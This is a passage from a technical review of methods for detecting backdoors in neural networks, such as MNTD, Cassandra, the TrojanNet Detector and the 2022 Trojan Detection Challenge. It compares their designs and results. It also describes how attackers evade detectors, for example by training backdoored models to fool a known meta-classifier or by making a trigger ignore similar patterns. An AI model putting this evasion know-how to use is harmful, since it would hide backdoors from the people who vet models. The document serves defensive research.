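| Electricity use, whole record | cannot run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, one or two words | cannot run | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

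Neural Cleanse can't run on the last three because they have only two classes, too few to look for an outlier. Where it does run, MNTD always beats it, but the gap is wide only on CIFAR10. The patches there cover at most 2.4 per cent of the image, and Liu and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse caught every trigger of that size on small colour photographs. Low accuracy may again partly explain the gap. The backdoored CIFAR10 suspects were about 60 per cent accurate, against 83 per cent for spoken commands and 98 per cent for digits, where Neural Cleanse did well. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the competing detectors, so differences in implementation could also have contributed.

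The one-class version is erratic, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the optimiser finds queries on which clean models agree, but nothing in the training favours queries on which a backdoored model would disagree with clean ones.

The full version worked well on backdoors that the random sampling never produces. On larger trigger shapes, such as a heart or a diagonal band, its AUC was 0.97 to 1.00 for digits and 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR10. It scored at least 0.98 on backdoors that move every class to the next one, where Neural Cleanse was near chance because no single target class stands out. It also scored at least 0.93 on two attacks that don't poison the training data. Its AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on cat-versus-dog classifiers whose architecture was left out of the reference models, though each figure is based on only 32 suspects.

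MNTD scanned a digit recogniser in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. But MNTD first needed about 14 hours of preparation, so it saves time overall only after scanning about 860 suspect models. Xu and colleagues report good results with as few as 256 reference models, which would lower the break-even point to fewer than 60 suspect models.

An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to pass the test, and Xu and colleagues found that this always worked. In their defence, they give the meta-classifier new random weights and tune only the queries, so the attacker can't know which meta-classifier the model has to fool. Against attackers who trained their models to fool a random meta-classifier of their own, this version had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.97. Without such an attacker, it averaged 0.96 over the nine tests, compared with 0.97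 for the ordinary version. Most of the detector's performance must therefore come from the queries, and leaving them untuned lowered the AUC by up to 30 per cent.

### MNTD compared with litmus patterns

| | Litmus patterns | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 800 for CIFAR10, 1,000 for traffic signs | 4,096 per task, trained on very little data |
| Triggers planted in them | Ten square patches | A new random patch or whole-input pattern for each model |
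| Assumed backdoor | From one victim class to one target class | From every class to one target class |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
| Access to the suspect | Logits | Class probabilities; for text, also the layer that receives word vectors |
| Clean data | None for the scan, but enough to train reference models | A small set, also to train reference models |

Both methods need labelled models for the suspect's exact task, so the difference in clean data is mostly a matter of how the data is counted. The choice of classifier may matter more, since a network with a hidden layer can learn to detect when any one class stands out, which logistic regression can't do directly. Xu and colleagues compare MNTD with four other detectors but not with litmus patterns, and their main experiments include no backdoor with a single victim class. The published scores therefore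 don't show which method is better.

### One-pixel signatures

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, train a classifier on labelled models too, but they don't learn the inputs. They start from a black image and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel (i, j) and class k, they record the highest probability that the class reaches as the pixel takes each possible value v:

$$S_k(i,j)=\max_{v}\ p_f\big(y=k\mid I_{i,j,v}\big)$$

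Here I_{i,j,v} is the black image with pixel (i, j) set to v. This produces one map per class, each the size of the input image, and an ordinary image classifier learns to distinguish the maps of clean models from those of backdoored ones. For a digit recogniser with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, this takes about 200,000 passes through the model, compared with ten for MNTD. Like MNTD, the method needs only the model's outputs.

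The reasoning is that a small trigger makes a class depend heavily on a few neighbouring pixels, so changing one of them should have an unusually large effect. In ten-class ImageNet models, the highest value in the average map was 0.90 for backdoored models and 0.07 for clean ones. For digits, the difference was much smaller, at 0.33 and 0.27 respectively. A faint trigger spread over the whole image would give no single pixel much influence, but Huang and colleagues tested only patches.

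Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on models with random patches as triggers and tested it on models whose triggers were small pictures of clothes. It correctly classified 96 per cent of digit models, 95 per cent of clothing models, 88 per cent of traffic-sign models and 89 per cent of ImageNet models. Neural Cleanse's accuracy was between 54 and 63 per cent, and ABS's was 66 per cent on the traffic-sign models, the only set they ran it on. The comparison may be unfair to Neural Cleanse, because its ordinary search would often miss label-specific backdoors. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor affecting all classes as a variant of their usual attack, which suggests that their main tests used label-specific ones.

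On digit models with an architecture absent from training, accuracy fell to between 77 and 85 per cent. A variant that treats each class's map as a separate training example did as well with 15 pairs of clean and backdoored models as the original did with 300. In principle, the variant could also scan models with any number of classes, which litmus patterns and MNTD can't do, though Huang and colleagues don't test this.

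### The 2022 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, put MNTD and trigger reconstruction on the same models. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe four tracks and a final round:

- In the detection track, teams had to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, and the organisers scored them by AUC.
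- In target label prediction, all the networks had backdoors, and teams had to name the target class.
- In trigger synthesis, teams had to locate the trigger. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area the two cover together.
- In the evasive track, teams had to plant backdoors that a set of baseline detectors would miss.
- In the final round, teams had to detect backdoors made with one of the best methods from the evasive track.

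The detection track had 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing, split evenly between MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and German traffic signs. All the networks for each dataset shared one architecture, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both used wide residual networks. Half of the networks had a backdoor: a trigger, either a patch or a whole-image pattern, made them assign images of every class to one target class. The organisers had modified the backdoors to make them harder to detect. Target label prediction and trigger synthesis each had another 2,000 networks, and the final round had 1,000 digit recognisers.

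| | Detection (AUC) | Target class (accuracy) | Trigger location (overlap) | Final round (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.74 | 55.7% | 6.6% | 0.60 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 41.6% | not run | 0.49 |
| MNTD | 0.63 | 28.6% | 5.5% | 0.50 |
| Best entry | 1.00 | 98.6% | 28.4% | 1.00 |

In the evasive track, the best teams produced backdoored networks that MNTD could not tell from clean ones.

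Neural Cleanse scored higher than MNTD on detection, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues had found. MNTD's average fell from 0.97 to 0.63. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain the drop, since three of MNTD's designers co-wrote the challenge paper. A shortage of reference models may have contributed, because teams had 250 labelled networks per dataset and the rules forbade training more. But Xu and colleagues had found about that number sufficient for digits.

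The modified backdoors are a more likely cause. According to the *Tracks* page on the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the baseline detectors did substantially worse on them than on ordinary backdoors. The organisers had trained the networks to respond to the exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. If learned queries work by partly resembling many triggers, as Kolouri and colleagues suggest for litmus patterns, this training would make the queries much less effective.

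The trigger-reconstruction baselines were not the best available either. In the forum post *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), an organiser explained that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and had not yet checked either version with the original designers. One team combined K-Arm with the improved search of Tao and colleagues and correctly identified the target class for 96.2 per cent of the networks, 40 percentage points more than Neural Cleanse.

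### What the winning detectors did

The winner of the detection track, a team from the online broker Exness, relied largely on weight analysis. Mazeika and colleagues report that the team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights, concatenated them, and trained simple regression models on them. This worked well on three of the four datasets but not on the traffic signs, where the networks were vision transformers. Most winning entries used different methods for different datasets, and Exness also used trigger reconstruction in the challenge. The team's account, *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (Exness, 2022), mentions three solutions but gives no technical detail. In the final round, one of the two teams with a perfect score fed the weights directly to a deep network designed for time series.

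These detectors are meta-classifiers like MNTD, but they examine a model's weights instead of its outputs. Although they succeed, outputs can still be a good basis for predicting other properties of a network. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) tested learned queries with a simple classifier, essentially MNTD's design, on four benchmarks for predicting such properties. Methods that treat a network's weights as a graph performed comparably to this design only when they also used the network's outputs on queries. A backdoor is harder to predict from outputs because the attacker wants them to look normal on everything except the trigger.

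### What a near-perfect score shows

The organisers used the same architectures, datasets and kinds of trigger for the detection track's training and test networks. An AUC of 1.00 on this test set shows that their backdoored networks differ consistently from their clean ones, but the difference need not be the backdoor itself. They made each backdoored network by training a clean one further, and Mazeika and colleagues don't mention any matching extra training for the clean networks. If there was none, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the extra training.

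The organisers knew that side effects of this kind could give the answer away. Their rules, published on the website Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), banned the use of a counter, stored in some layers, that records how many batches of data a network has processed in training. *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022) records that the organisers also replaced the first release of the networks because a loophole affected the validation set. But the rules allowed any feature computed from the trained weights, which may carry a subtler trace of the training history. Teams could also use statistics of the whole test set, for example by clustering the networks, which a user with only one downloaded model cannot do.

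MNTD's reference models have a similar flaw. The defender adds poisoned images to the clean training set, so the backdoored models train on 5 to 50 per cent more images than the clean models. One could check for this by training clean models for just as long on images with a harmless pattern and correct labels. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues describe such a control.

The final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge used backdoors planted by a different method. The organisers had announced that teams would get no new training data and should reuse their detectors unchanged. If the winning teams did so, their perfect scores are some evidence that their detectors generalise across methods of planting backdoors. Still, all the networks were digit recognisers built by the same organisers.

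A larger change can make weight analysis fail. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear classifier of sorted weights got AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on the challenge's networks, but scored close to chance in a TrojAI round whose test models differed from the training models. Learned queries may work better than weight analysis when the change is an unfamiliar architecture. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) reports that when architectures vary, methods based on queries predict the accuracy of image classifiers much better than methods based on weights. The challenge used a single architecture for each dataset, so this possible advantage of MNTD could not affect its score.

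## Cassandra: universal adversarial perturbations as model fingerprints

With litmus patterns and MNTD, the defender fixes her test inputs before she has seen the suspect model. If the model's backdoor differs too much from those she trained on, the inputs may fail to expose it. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) instead computes new inputs for each suspect model. It searches for universal adversarial perturbations, each a single small change that makes the model misclassify most images. A neural network trained on perturbations from models labelled clean or backdoored then uses them to classify the suspect. The perturbations serve as a fingerprint of the model. They do not have to resemble the trigger, and the search does not have to try each class as a possible target.

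Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) published a revised version in *IEEE Access* under the same title, with a simpler detector and more test models.

### The decision-boundary argument

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. Zhang and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor changes these boundaries. Adding the trigger changes an image only slightly, yet the network must then assign it to the target class, so a boundary has to move close to the original image. The network must also become more sensitive to local patterns, because the trigger is one. They therefore expect a backdoored model's perturbations to look different from a clean model's, to contain a concentrated patch of strong changes, and to need less energy. Energy here is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

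The journal version makes the argument more precise. If a model has a universal backdoor, stamping the trigger on almost any clean image changes the predicted class, so almost every clean image can be moved across a decision boundary by changing no more pixels than the trigger contains. A clean model need not have this property.

But this distance counts changed pixels, while Cassandra limits its perturbations by either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image can be close to a boundary by one measure and far from it by another. A trigger that covers 1 per cent of a 224-by-224 colour image contains about 1,500 pixel values. If pixel values have a range of 1, changing each of these by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of about 19, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached their best accuracy with an L2 limit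 of 10.

A perturbation within that limit often can't contain the whole trigger, so the argument also depends on the network responding to weaker or partial versions of it. Many backdoored networks do, which is why Neural Cleanse could find working patterns smaller than the planted ones. But an attacker can train a network to ignore patterns similar to the trigger, as the organisers of the 2022 challenge did.

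### From perturbations to a probability

The defender splits her clean images into ten batches and computes perturbations for each. She uses DeepFool, an algorithm that finds a short step from an image to the nearest decision boundary by treating the model as linear around that image. Let k be the image's current class. For every other class j, let m_j be the score of j minus the score of k, and let n_j be the gradient of this difference, the direction in which it grows fastest. The nearest boundary and the step to it are then

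$$l=\arg\min_{j\neq k}\frac{|m_j|}{\lVert n_j\rVert_2},\qquad r=\frac{|m_l|}{\lVert n_l\rVert_2^2}\,n_l$$

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the class changes. The defender combines these steps over the images in a batch, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do. She stops when the perturbation fools the model on 80 per cent of the images or after a maximum number of iterations. She does this once under each norm, which gives ten pairs of perturbations.

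The preprint describes each perturbation in three ways. To look for traces of a trigger, the detector slides a 50-by-50 window over a greyscale copy, keeps the position with the highest energy, and condenses its 2,500 values into 256 numbers. It also passes the whole perturbation through MobileNetV3, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, which returns 1,280 numbers. The last number is the attack difficulty,

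$$\gamma=\frac{E}{S}$$

where E is the energy and S the fooling rate. A perturbation with an energy of 400 has an attack difficulty of 500 if it fools the model on 80 per cent of images, and 800 if it fools it on only half. Energy alone would make these two models look equally easy to attack. The correction is rough, since it assumes that the fooling rate grows in proportion to the energy.

Each perturbation yields 1,537 numbers. The detector processes the L∞ and L2 perturbations in separate streams, which have the same design but different weights. A final layer combines the streams' outputs into the probability that the network has a backdoor, and the detector averages this probability over the ten batches.

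### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the preprint version on digit recognisers they had trained themselves and on TrojAI's first two public collections, NIST-Round0 and NIST-Round1. The TrojAI models classify five kinds of artificial traffic sign placed on photographs of roads. The figures are percentages of models classified correctly, averaged over five splits into training and test models:

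| Models | Number | Neural Cleanse | Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 76.6 | 94.4 |
| NIST-Round0 | 200 | 67.5 | 92.5 |
| NIST-Round1 | 1,000 | 74.0 | 92.0 |

They suggest that Neural Cleanse did badly because it is hard to choose a good threshold and because reconstruction struggles with complex triggers. The second reason does not fit NIST-Round1, where the triggers were polygons of a single colour, according to *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021). The NIST-Round1 models were also well trained, unlike the ones used to test litmus patterns, and their average accuracy on clean images was above 99.6 per cent.

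The threshold is a better explanation. With five classes, Neural Cleanse has to find an outlier among five numbers, using a cut-off its designers fixed in advance, while Cassandra learned its cut-off from hundreds of labelled models of the same kind. Neural Cleanse's results also vary a good deal depending on who runs it. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with Cassandra, reports only 57.7 per cent for Neural Cleanse on NIST-Round1.

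To find out which parts of the detector matter, Zhang and colleagues removed some of them and measured the accuracy on NIST-Round0:

| Perturbations | Without attack difficulty | With attack difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One L∞ perturbation from all the clean images | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Ten L∞ perturbations, one per batch | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Ten perturbations under each norm | 85.0 | 92.5 |

Computing ten perturbations instead of one helps most, followed by adding the attack difficulty. The second norm helps only in combination with the attack difficulty, and the gain of 2.5 points is five models out of 200. There is little evidence that the 50-by-50 window contributed anything. No trial leaves it out, and the journal version drops it and relies on MobileNetV3 to pick up local patterns. Zhang and colleagues still report better accuracy for that version than for earlier detectors on five of six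 datasets, and comparable accuracy on the sixth.

Cassandra also did well on models that the TrojAI organisers kept hidden. In a 10 June 2020 snapshot of the NIST-Round0 leaderboard, it had an AUC of 0.983 and a cross-entropy of 0.160, compared with 0.958 and 0.288 for the other teams' best results. The programme's goal was a cross-entropy of 0.347 or less. But Zhang and colleagues list only two other teams, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that TrojAI's models and attacks became more complex from round to round.

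The preprint version takes about 560 seconds per model on one graphics card. The journal version takes 300 seconds on the TrojAI models, compared with 1,432 for Neural Cleanse. This advantage should grow with the number of classes, since Cassandra computes the same number of perturbations whether the model has five classes or a thousand. Cassandra is still far slower than litmus patterns. Both methods require the defender to collect and label models beforehand, but Cassandra also requires her to compute perturbations for each of them.

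The journal version can also work without clean images, taking 216 seconds per model. It starts with random noise and adjusts it to activate all the network's layers as strongly as possible, which disrupts the features the network normally uses. Zhang and colleagues report that this variant is nearly as accurate as the method that uses clean images and beats earlier detectors on four of the six datasets.

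### Predicting the target class

If the detector classifies a model as backdoored, a second stage tries to identify the target class. For each class, it computes a perturbation intended to move images into that class. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs little compute because it takes a single step. It then calculates the attack difficulty from the share of images that the perturbation moves, and looks for an outlier using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does.

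| | MNIST | NIST-Round0 | NIST-Round1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test alone | 76.1 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| After Cassandra's own verdict | 90.0 | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| After a perfect verdict | 95.0 | 98.8 | 91.7 |

These percentages suggest that attack difficulty is a good way to identify the target once the defender knows there is one. The same test does much worse without the trained classifier, presumably because clean models have outliers too.

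Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not support their further claim that attack difficulty reveals the target class where the L1 norm used by Neural Cleanse fails. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so its perturbations have nearly the same L1 norm for every class, and attack difficulty here mostly measures the success rate. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of masks it has minimized, which can differ widely. The NIST-Round0 result may also be easier to achieve than it looks, because the preprint describes the backdoors in that collection as moving images to class 0. If all of them do, always answering "class 0" would be right every time.

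### Is low perturbation energy specific to backdoors?

Clean networks also have universal perturbations, so Cassandra relies on these differing consistently in degree or appearance from those of backdoored networks. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues plot energy against fooling rate for all the NIST-Round1 models, and the clean and backdoored models overlap. They report that attack difficulty clearly separates the two groups, but illustrate this with only a handful of randomly chosen models from another collection.

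Edraki and colleagues tested the boundary argument more directly. They trained more than 3,000 models and used DeepFool to measure each model's margin, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest decision boundary:

| Models | Clean | All classes to one target | Each class to a different target |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-Round0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | none |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 |
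| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 |

When a backdoor has a single target class, the margin is always smaller than in clean models, as Zhang and colleagues predict. The reduction ranges from 40 per cent on NIST-Round0 to less than 3 per cent on CIFAR10. When each class has a different target, the margin on CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST is larger than in clean models. Edraki and colleagues think that the poisoned images then act as a regulariser, smoothing the boundary instead of bending it.

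Edraki and colleagues also found that, for both kinds of backdoor on these two datasets, the shortest steps to the boundary from different images were more closely aligned in backdoored models than in clean ones. They measured this by scaling the steps to equal length, collecting them in a matrix and computing its singular values, which show how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell off faster for backdoored models.

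Their detector averages the directions over a small batch of images, scales the result to a fixed length, adds it to the remaining images, and reports a backdoor if the model misclassifies more than half of them. On CIFAR10, it correctly classified 99.4 per cent of the models whose backdoors had several targets, even though these models had larger margins than clean ones. A shared direction can explain that result, but closeness to the boundary can't. A universal perturbation is by definition a direction that works for most images, so some of Cassandra's success may come from alignment rather than lower energy.

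In *Attack To Defend*, Fares and Nandakumar (2024) recorded the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most when they added an adversarial perturbation computed for the same image. The two sets overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, though the difference was clearer for some architectures and backdoor types than for others. This is the best evidence that such perturbations exploit the backdoor itself and not just general fragility.

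Still, many things besides a backdoor affect how easy a model is to fool. Edraki and colleagues' detector was 83 per cent accurate on NIST-Round1 but only 61 per cent on the third round, whose models had undergone adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the small number of clean images supplied with those models. In the journal version of *Cassandra*, accuracy fell by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset, when the test models had architectures absent from the training set, which suggests that the perturbations also reflect architecture.

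### Dependence on labelled models

Edraki and colleagues' detector, which applies a threshold to a single number, was 85.0 per cent accurate on NIST-Round0 and 83.4 per cent on NIST-Round1. Cassandra scored 92.5 and 92.0 per cent, so its trained classifier, extra perturbations and image features together added about eight points. This difference is a rough estimate of what the labelled models contribute. A defender without them could achieve most of Cassandra's accuracy with a simple threshold, at least on these early collections.

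With so few models to train on, the classifier could also have learned accidental features of the collections. Zhang and colleagues had 160 NIST-Round0 training models in each split, while MobileNetV3 alone has 5.5 million parameters. Each of the preprint's collections contained only three architectures. In the TrojAI collections, the training and test models recognised the same kind of traffic sign and came from the same process. Good results on the hidden leaderboard models rule out simple memorisation, but those models came from the same process too.

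The digit recognisers, which had two types of trigger, provide a limited test of unfamiliar triggers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one type and tested it on the other, its accuracy was 90.0 or 91.7 per cent, hardly lower than when they used the same type for both.

Label-specific backdoors are harder to detect this way, and the TrojAI models in these tests didn't include them. If the attacker chooses one victim class out of five, the backdoor can help a perturbation fool the model on only about a fifth of the images. Cassandra keeps searching until the perturbation fools the model on 80 per cent of them, so most of the perturbation's effect would have to come from something other than the backdoor. With 43 classes, the backdoor would help on only about 2 per cent of the images.

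Fares and Nandakumar retested Cassandra on newer attacks. Besides patches and blended images, they used triggers that slightly warp the picture, triggers that differ from image to image, and attacks that never change a training label. The figures are percentages of models classified correctly, with their own method, Attack To Defend, in the last column for each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR10: Cassandra | Neural Cleanse | Attack To Defend | Traffic signs: Cassandra | Neural Cleanse | Attack To Defend |
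|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91 | 74 | 93 | 99 | 93 | 97 |
| Blended image | 85 | 66 | 87 | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| Warping | 58 | 70 | 100 | 93 | 75 | 100 |
| Visible, varies by image | 62 | 70 | 95 | 50 | 68 | 100 |
| Unchanged labels | 85 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Wave pattern, unchanged labels | 60 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 55 | 96 |
| Invisible, varies by image | 55 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 95 | 100 |

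Cassandra still beat Neural Cleanse on patches and blended images. On the other attacks, neither was consistently better. Where Cassandra's accuracy was 50 per cent, it probably classified every model as clean, which Fares and Nandakumar give as the main reason for such scores.

They attribute the failures to the trained classifier, which has not seen these attacks. Their own results support this. Attack To Defend starts from the same idea, that backdoored models are easier to fool, but does not train on labelled models. The defender trains a small reference model on her clean data, computes perturbations that fool it, and applies them to the suspect. The suspect's sensitivity is

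$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two terms are its accuracies on clean and perturbed images. If accuracy falls from 90 to 27 per cent, the sensitivity is 0.7, and a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all their datasets. The method caught most of the backdoors that Cassandra missed, so those models apparently were easier to fool, and Cassandra's classifier failed to recognise it. However, Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, which requires some models known to be clean. Their figures also need confirmation from researchers who did not design the method.

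### Later detectors and the return to reconstruction

Universal perturbations can also help identify inputs that contain a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes adding one to each incoming image. An ordinary image usually changes class, while an image with a trigger tends to stay in the target class because the trigger outweighs the perturbation. This works only once an attacker has started using the backdoor. *Model X-ray* (2024) describes how to draw a two-dimensional slice of a model's decision boundaries using only its predicted labels, and reports visible differences between clean and backdoored models.

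Other detectors move closer to trigger reconstruction. Huster and Ekwedike compute a separate perturbation δ_j for each of n clean images and test whether it also fools the model on the others. Of the n² pairs of an image and a perturbation, let N_k be the number in which the model switches to class k from some other class. Their better measure, fool concentration, is the largest of these counts as a share of all the pairs:

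$$\mathrm{FC}=\frac{\max_k N_k}{n^2}$$

Cassandra's fooling rate does not measure which classes the model assigns to misclassified images, although a backdoored model should assign most of them to the backdoor's target class. On Fashion-MNIST, the concentration of misclassifications across classes was 0.02 or 0.03 for clean models and between 0.15 and 0.77 for backdoored ones.

Huster and Ekwedike's detector had AUCs of 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83 on the first three TrojAI rounds. It needs labelled models only to combine and calibrate a few measurements. For polygon triggers, one clean and one backdoored model were enough for an AUC above 0.8. Huster and Ekwedike restrict the search to changes that resemble likely triggers, such as sparse pixels or photo filters, and call this reverse engineering. The method does not require an accurate reconstruction of the trigger, but they found that better reconstructions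 usually separated clean and backdoored models more clearly.

*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) returns to reconstructing the trigger. For each class, it uses about 300 clean images to compute a universal perturbation that moves images into that class. It then splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern and optimises both, much as Neural Cleanse does, with an extra term that keeps the altered image similar to the original. The universal perturbation mainly provides a better starting point than random noise. Like Neural Cleanse, the method flags a model as backdoored if one class has an unusually small result. In one backdoored model, the target class's result had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8 for the other classes.

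Universal Soldier detected 98 of 100 backdoored CIFAR10 models with small patches, compared with 93 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected all 15 models whose trigger changes with the input, while Neural Cleanse detected none. On German traffic signs, Universal Soldier detected 25 of 30 backdoored models and Neural Cleanse detected all 30, while each wrongly flagged three of 15 clean models. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues attribute Universal Soldier's weaker result to a shortage of images, since it had only 300 for 43 classes, or fewer than ten per class, whereas Neural Cleanse had the whole training set.

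On ImageNet models, the optimisation took under five minutes per class, compared with 18 to 25 minutes for Neural Cleanse. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues say that computing the starting perturbation adds little time because it can be done once and the result reused for similar models. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why the method works. A perturbation computed on one model can't carry information about a backdoor that exists only in another, so a defender who reuses it must rely on the reconstruction step to find the backdoor.

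## TrojanNet Detector and detection without clean data

Cassandra needs labelled models because the perturbations of a single model are hard to interpret. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead compares perturbations within one model. For each class, the defender computes one perturbation for all her images together and a separate one for each image. If the class is the target of a backdoor, both kinds of perturbation should exploit the backdoor's shortcut and so produce similar features inside the network. For any other class, there is no particular reason for the features to be similar.

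The TrojanNet Detector needs at least one clean image per class. The same researchers also designed a version that starts from random noise and needs no clean images. Several later detectors also need no clean data, though most still need labelled models to set a threshold.

### Comparing two kinds of perturbation

Both perturbations use the mask m and pattern δ of Neural Cleanse, which turn an image x into x̂ as before. For a candidate class k, let D_k be the clean images that the model assigns to k, and D_k⁻ all the others. The defender finds the universal perturbation by solving

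$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x_i\in D_k^-}\max\Big\{f_{y_i}(\hat x_i)-\max_{t\ne y_i}f_t(\hat x_i),\,-\tau\Big\}+\sum_{x_i\in D_k}\max\Big\{\max_{t\ne k}f_t(\hat x_i)-f_k(\hat x_i),\,-\tau\Big\}+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here f_t is the logit for class t, and y_i is the class the model assigns to the unaltered image. The first sum falls as images outside class k change class, and the second falls as images in class k keep theirs. The constant τ limits how much each image can lower the sum, so the search doesn't keep optimizing for images that already have the desired result.

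The objective doesn't specify which class the images outside class k should be moved to. But if k is the target of a backdoor, the trigger is an easy solution, because it moves all of those images into k and doesn't change the classification of images already in k.

The perturbation for a single image x_i does have a specified destination, class k:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \max\Big\{\max_{t\ne k}f_t(\hat x_i)-f_k(\hat x_i),\,-\tau\Big\}+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

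The defender now has two altered copies of each image outside class k. She runs both through the network and records the features r that it passes to its final classification layers. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features:

$$v_i^{(k)}=\frac{r(\hat x_i^{\,\text{univ}})\cdot r(\hat x_i^{\,\text{single}})}{\lVert r(\hat x_i^{\,\text{univ}})\rVert\,\lVert r(\hat x_i^{\,\text{single}})\rVert}$$

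The similarity is 1 if the features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The defender takes the median over the images (or another percentile) and reports a backdoor with target k if that value exceeds a threshold. If five images give similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.40, the median is 0.93, so the one unsuccessful search does not change the result. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' example, the similarities for the target class were close to 1, while those for other classes were spread around 0.

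Unlike Neural Cleanse, the TrojanNet Detector does not use the size of the mask to decide whether a model is backdoored, and the pattern it recovers need not look like the trigger. But the defender still has to search for masks and patterns, and has to run many more searches. With two images for each of 43 traffic signs, each candidate class requires one universal search and 84 single-image searches, or 3,655 searches across all 43 classes. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 592 seconds per CIFAR10 model for the TrojanNet Detector and 308 for Neural Cleanse. For models with 200 classes, the TrojanNet Detector took almost 15 hours and Neural Cleanse about three.

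### Results with a few clean images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained 85 clean and 85 backdoored models on CIFAR10, traffic signs and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and, on ImageNet, watermarks. The detector used five clean images per class, or two for the traffic signs.

| Detector and decision rule | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
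|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet Detector, threshold of 0.7 | 84 of 85 | 82 of 85 |
| TrojanNet Detector, outlier test | 67 of 85 | 74 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, outlier test | 54 of 85 | 48 of 85 |

The outlier test comes from Neural Cleanse and allows a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold fitted to similar models. With this test, the TrojanNet Detector classified 83 per cent of the models correctly, compared with 60 per cent for Neural Cleanse. With the fixed threshold, its accuracy was 98 per cent. So about 23 of its 38 percentage points of advantage come from the similarity statistic, and the rest depend on knowing a good threshold. The researchers don't describe a separate set of models for choosing the 0.7 threshold. They also don't state how many clean images they gave Neural Cleanse, which does worse when it has few.

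On CIFAR10, one image per class gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for two and 1.00 for five. Weakly planted backdoors were harder to detect. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.5 per cent of the training images, the trigger worked 30 per cent of the time and the AUC fell to 0.82. This is not a serious weakness in the detector, because an attacker gains little from a trigger that usually fails.

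Label-specific backdoors could be a more serious problem, as they are for Cassandra, and the tests with clean images did not include any. Even if the two perturbations agreed on the victim-class images, those images would be a small minority, so the median would not show the agreement.

### Starting from noise

For the data-free version, the defender starts from random images and looks for a change that excites the network's internal neurons as strongly as possible:

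$$\max_{m,\delta,w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,r_j(\hat x)-\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{with}\quad w_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_j w_j=1$$

The weights w let the search concentrate on the important neurons. Because the weights must add up to 1, the best choice for any given image is to put all the weight on the most active neuron. The search therefore tends towards a single, highly excitable neuron. It resembles ABS in this respect.

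No class appears in the objective. The defender brings in the classes afterwards, by measuring how much the change raised each class's logit, on average, over N starting images:

$$L_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat x_i)-f_k(x_i)\big]$$

If L_k exceeds a threshold, she reports a backdoor with target class k. This assumes that a backdoored network contains neurons that respond unusually strongly to the trigger and feed directly into the target class. In one backdoored model, the target's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten starting images, while no logit in a clean model rose by more than 10.

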